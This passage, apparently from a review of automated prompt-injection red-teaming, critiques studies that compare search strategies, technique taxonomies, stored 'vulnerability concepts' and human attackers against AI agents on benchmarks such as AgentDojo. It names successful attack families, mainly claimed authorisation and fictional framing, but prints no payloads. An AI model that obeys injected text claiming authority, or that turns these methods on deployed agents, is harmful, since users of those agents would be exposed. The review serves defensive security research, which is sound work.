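In one test, Bhatt and colleagues added bonus points for novelty, for triggering security rules and above all for signs that an injection had caused harm. Findings fell from 16 to 1, and the agent's tool calls fell from 84 to 7. They conclude that the bonuses drew the search into a local optimum. But neither version found a verified attack, and each ran only once, with the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices).

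The paper's results from other seeds show that this comparison can prove little. The paper ran the search without bonuses on five seeds, using two descriptors. The simpler one recorded only the names of the tools the agent called. The fuller one, which the bonus test used, also recorded the details of each call and the user's messages, to distinguish one refusal from another.

| Random seed | Findings, tool names only | Findings, fuller descriptor |
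|---|---|---|
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The bonus test used seed 42. On each of the other four seeds, there were between 0 and 4 findings that a search without bonuses could have lost. The fuller descriptor's apparent advantage also comes entirely from seed 42. Without that seed, both descriptors average 1.75.

With the bonuses added to the simpler descriptor, findings rose from 2 to 18, again with no verified attacks. A search can easily raise its score by triggering more false alarms, so the bonuses may have been a misspecified proxy. But this test also used only seed 42.

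Another experiment compared one long search with an ensemble, a group of shorter searches whose results the tester combines. Each setup had a total of 180 seconds of search.

| Search | Verified attacks | Types of attack |
|---|---|---|
| One optimised searcher | 5 | 1 |
| One simple searcher | 0 | 0 |
| Three simple searchers with the same strategy | 3 | 2 |
| Three searchers with different strategies | 2 | 2 |

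Bhatt and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which the optimised searcher found more attacks and the ensembles found more types. The detailed results give less support to using different strategies. One member of the mixed ensemble, which used only tool names as its descriptor, found both verified attacks, and the other two members found none. The variety therefore came from a single simple searcher that ran for 60 seconds. A simple searcher that ran alone for 180 seconds found nothing, which again suggests that chance played a large part.

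A larger experiment comes closer to the repeated-run control described earlier. It used up to 100 searchers, each with a different seed and a full 60 seconds. About 20 searchers were enough to find four attack types. Adding more raised the number of verified attacks to 54 but produced no new types. This would have been a good point to switch some searchers to novelty search and look for a fifth type, but the study did not try it.

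### Working through a fixed list of techniques

*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) provides the clearest comparison at an equal number of attempts. It targets Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents for banking, Slack, travel and office work, with 949 scenarios that each pair a user's task with an attacker's goal.

One strategy started with the benchmark's attack template, which works on 10.4% of the scenarios, and kept rewriting it in response to a judge's explanation of each failure. The other worked through a taxonomy of prompt injections that divides 34 techniques into 132 narrower ones. It tried the template once, wrote an injection for each of the 132 entries, and then revised each failure up to three times, for a maximum of 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts per scenario. Both strategies ended the search on a scenario after the first success.

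| Strategy, with up to 529 attempts per scenario | Scenarios with a success | Techniques that succeeded, out of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the strong template | 67.0% | 20 |
| Sweep the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 |

The template strategy had found all 20 of its techniques by the hundredth attempt, and 99% of its successes still used a technique from the original template. The sweep had found 24 techniques by then and went on to find seven more.

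This looks like narrowing rather than deception, because staying close to a strong starting point left many other ways of succeeding untested but rarely prevented a success. After up to 601 attempts per scenario, the template strategy had succeeded on 68.2% of the 949 scenarios, and the two strategies together on 70.6%. The sweep therefore added only about 23 scenarios, and another run of the template strategy might have succeeded on some of those. The template strategy succeeded on roughly 260 scenarios that the sweep missed.

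The template strategy lost its large lead over the sweep when it started from a weak template. On IPI Arena, a second benchmark, the same template worked on none of the 41 scenarios. With the same limit on attempts, rewriting it broke 12 scenarios and the sweep broke 14, a difference too small to show that the sweep was better.

Damianakis and Psounis also tested the attacker that Yin and colleagues had trained against increasingly robust targets. With the same amount of compute, including an estimate for its training, it succeeded on 84.1% of the AgentDojo scenarios. In a longer run, its successes covered only 21 techniques, and over 99% of the successes claimed some kind of authority. In equal samples of 98 successes, the sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average and the trained attacker covered 16.5.

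The sweep has an advantage here because the researchers used the same taxonomy to write its attacks and to count them. To reduce this bias, they had a separate model label every successful injection from its text alone. They also measured embedding distance, which does not use the taxonomy. On scenarios that the template had not broken, the sweep's attacks were the most varied. Over all scenarios, the attacks from an attacker called PIMiner were as varied as the sweep's when measured with one embedding model and more varied when measured with another.

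The techniques describe how an injection is written, not what the agent did or why it failed, so 31 techniques may expose far fewer than 31 weaknesses. Unlike novelty search, the sweep works through the same list regardless of the results, so it has the same blind spot as a fixed grid.

Very robust targets yield too few successes to compare the strategies. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, both strategies succeeded on only six of 97 scenarios, compared with four for the template alone.

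### Storing explanations instead of attacks

Most archives store attacks that worked. If a stored attack fails after the developer updates the agent, the tester cannot tell whether the update removed the weakness or only stopped that attack. Mao and colleagues built a research agent that instead stores explanations, which they call vulnerability concepts. Each one includes the reason an attack works, the condition it needs and the evidence that would refute the explanation.

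The agent commits to a hypothesis before writing the attack, so that it cannot invent an explanation afterwards. It then runs the attack and checks the target's log against the hypothesis. An explanation enters the final collection if it has at least three confirmations, at least one attack that caused the harm, and

(c + 1) / (n + 2) ≥ 0.6,

where c is the number of confirmations and n the number of conclusive tests. Three confirmations in four tests give 0.67, which is enough. Three in five give 0.57, which is not. A refuted explanation stays on record and steers the agent towards other mechanisms. The agent alternates between looking for new mechanisms and studying known ones, and every ten rounds a separate critic looks for gaps in coverage.

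Mao and colleagues tested the method on two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, each with three underlying models, using three benchmarks. After the search, each method had one attempt at each new case, with no feedback. The stored explanations led to successful attacks in 47.0% of cases on average. The best baseline produced by search, an attack-generating program that a language model had improved over many rounds, reached 32.8%. T-MAP's stored archive averaged 31.9%.

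These baselines were weaker than they look, because replaying the benchmarks' published attacks succeeded about 37% of the time, more often than any of the search-based baselines. The test also measured how well old results carry over to new cases, while T-MAP's strength is adapting to a target over hundreds of attempts, so its lower figure here does not mean that it searches badly.

The research agent also used stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, while the baselines searched with Qwen 3.7 Max. Mao and colleagues reran their method with Qwen 3.7 Max against one target model. Averaged over the three benchmarks, its lead over the best of four baselines fell from about 16 percentage points to 8, and on one benchmark the two tied. The method therefore seems to help, but about half of its advantage in this setting came from the stronger models.

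The method needed fewer tests of the target than any baseline, with 594 on Claude Code compared with at least 826 for the baselines. That count excludes forming hypotheses and reviewing logs, so the method may not have taken less work overall.

Success during the search was a poor predictor of success on new cases. In one setting, removing the critic lowered the success rate during the search only from 74.0% to 72.5%, but it lowered the success rate on new cases by about 18 percentage points.

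The search produced 117 explanations, which Mao and colleagues grouped into eight families. Claimed authorisation appeared in 15 of the 18 combinations of agent, model and benchmark, while fictional framing appeared in only two. They did not count how many families the baselines found, so the study does not show that storing explanations improves coverage.

They tested the explanations by repairing the agents. For each of seven attack families, they added a check aimed at the condition the attacks needed, such as verifying authorisation before a privileged action. The success rate of each family's attacks then fell by 36 percentage points on average. This supports the explanations, but replaying the other families' attacks against each repaired agent would also have shown whether the families exploit separate weaknesses.

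### People and automated search

Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated search on 29 selected agent scenarios. People collectively broke all of them, and the automated search broke 69%. A scenario counted as broken if any participant succeeded. The automated search had one run of up to 800 queries per scenario, with no restarts.

A large group can do very well on this measure even if its members usually fail. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of breaking a scenario, there is a 99.4% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). Several hundred people may have tried some of the scenarios. Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs to help the automated search, because its results vary a lot.

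The results for individuals are closer. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best broke 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two broke fewer than the search. This comparison is still unequal, because people chose how much effort to put into each scenario.

The comparison therefore does not show whether greater creativity or many independent attempts led people to the attacks that the search missed. A tester could find out by giving each person the same number of attempts per scenario and comparing the group with an equal number of separate automated runs.
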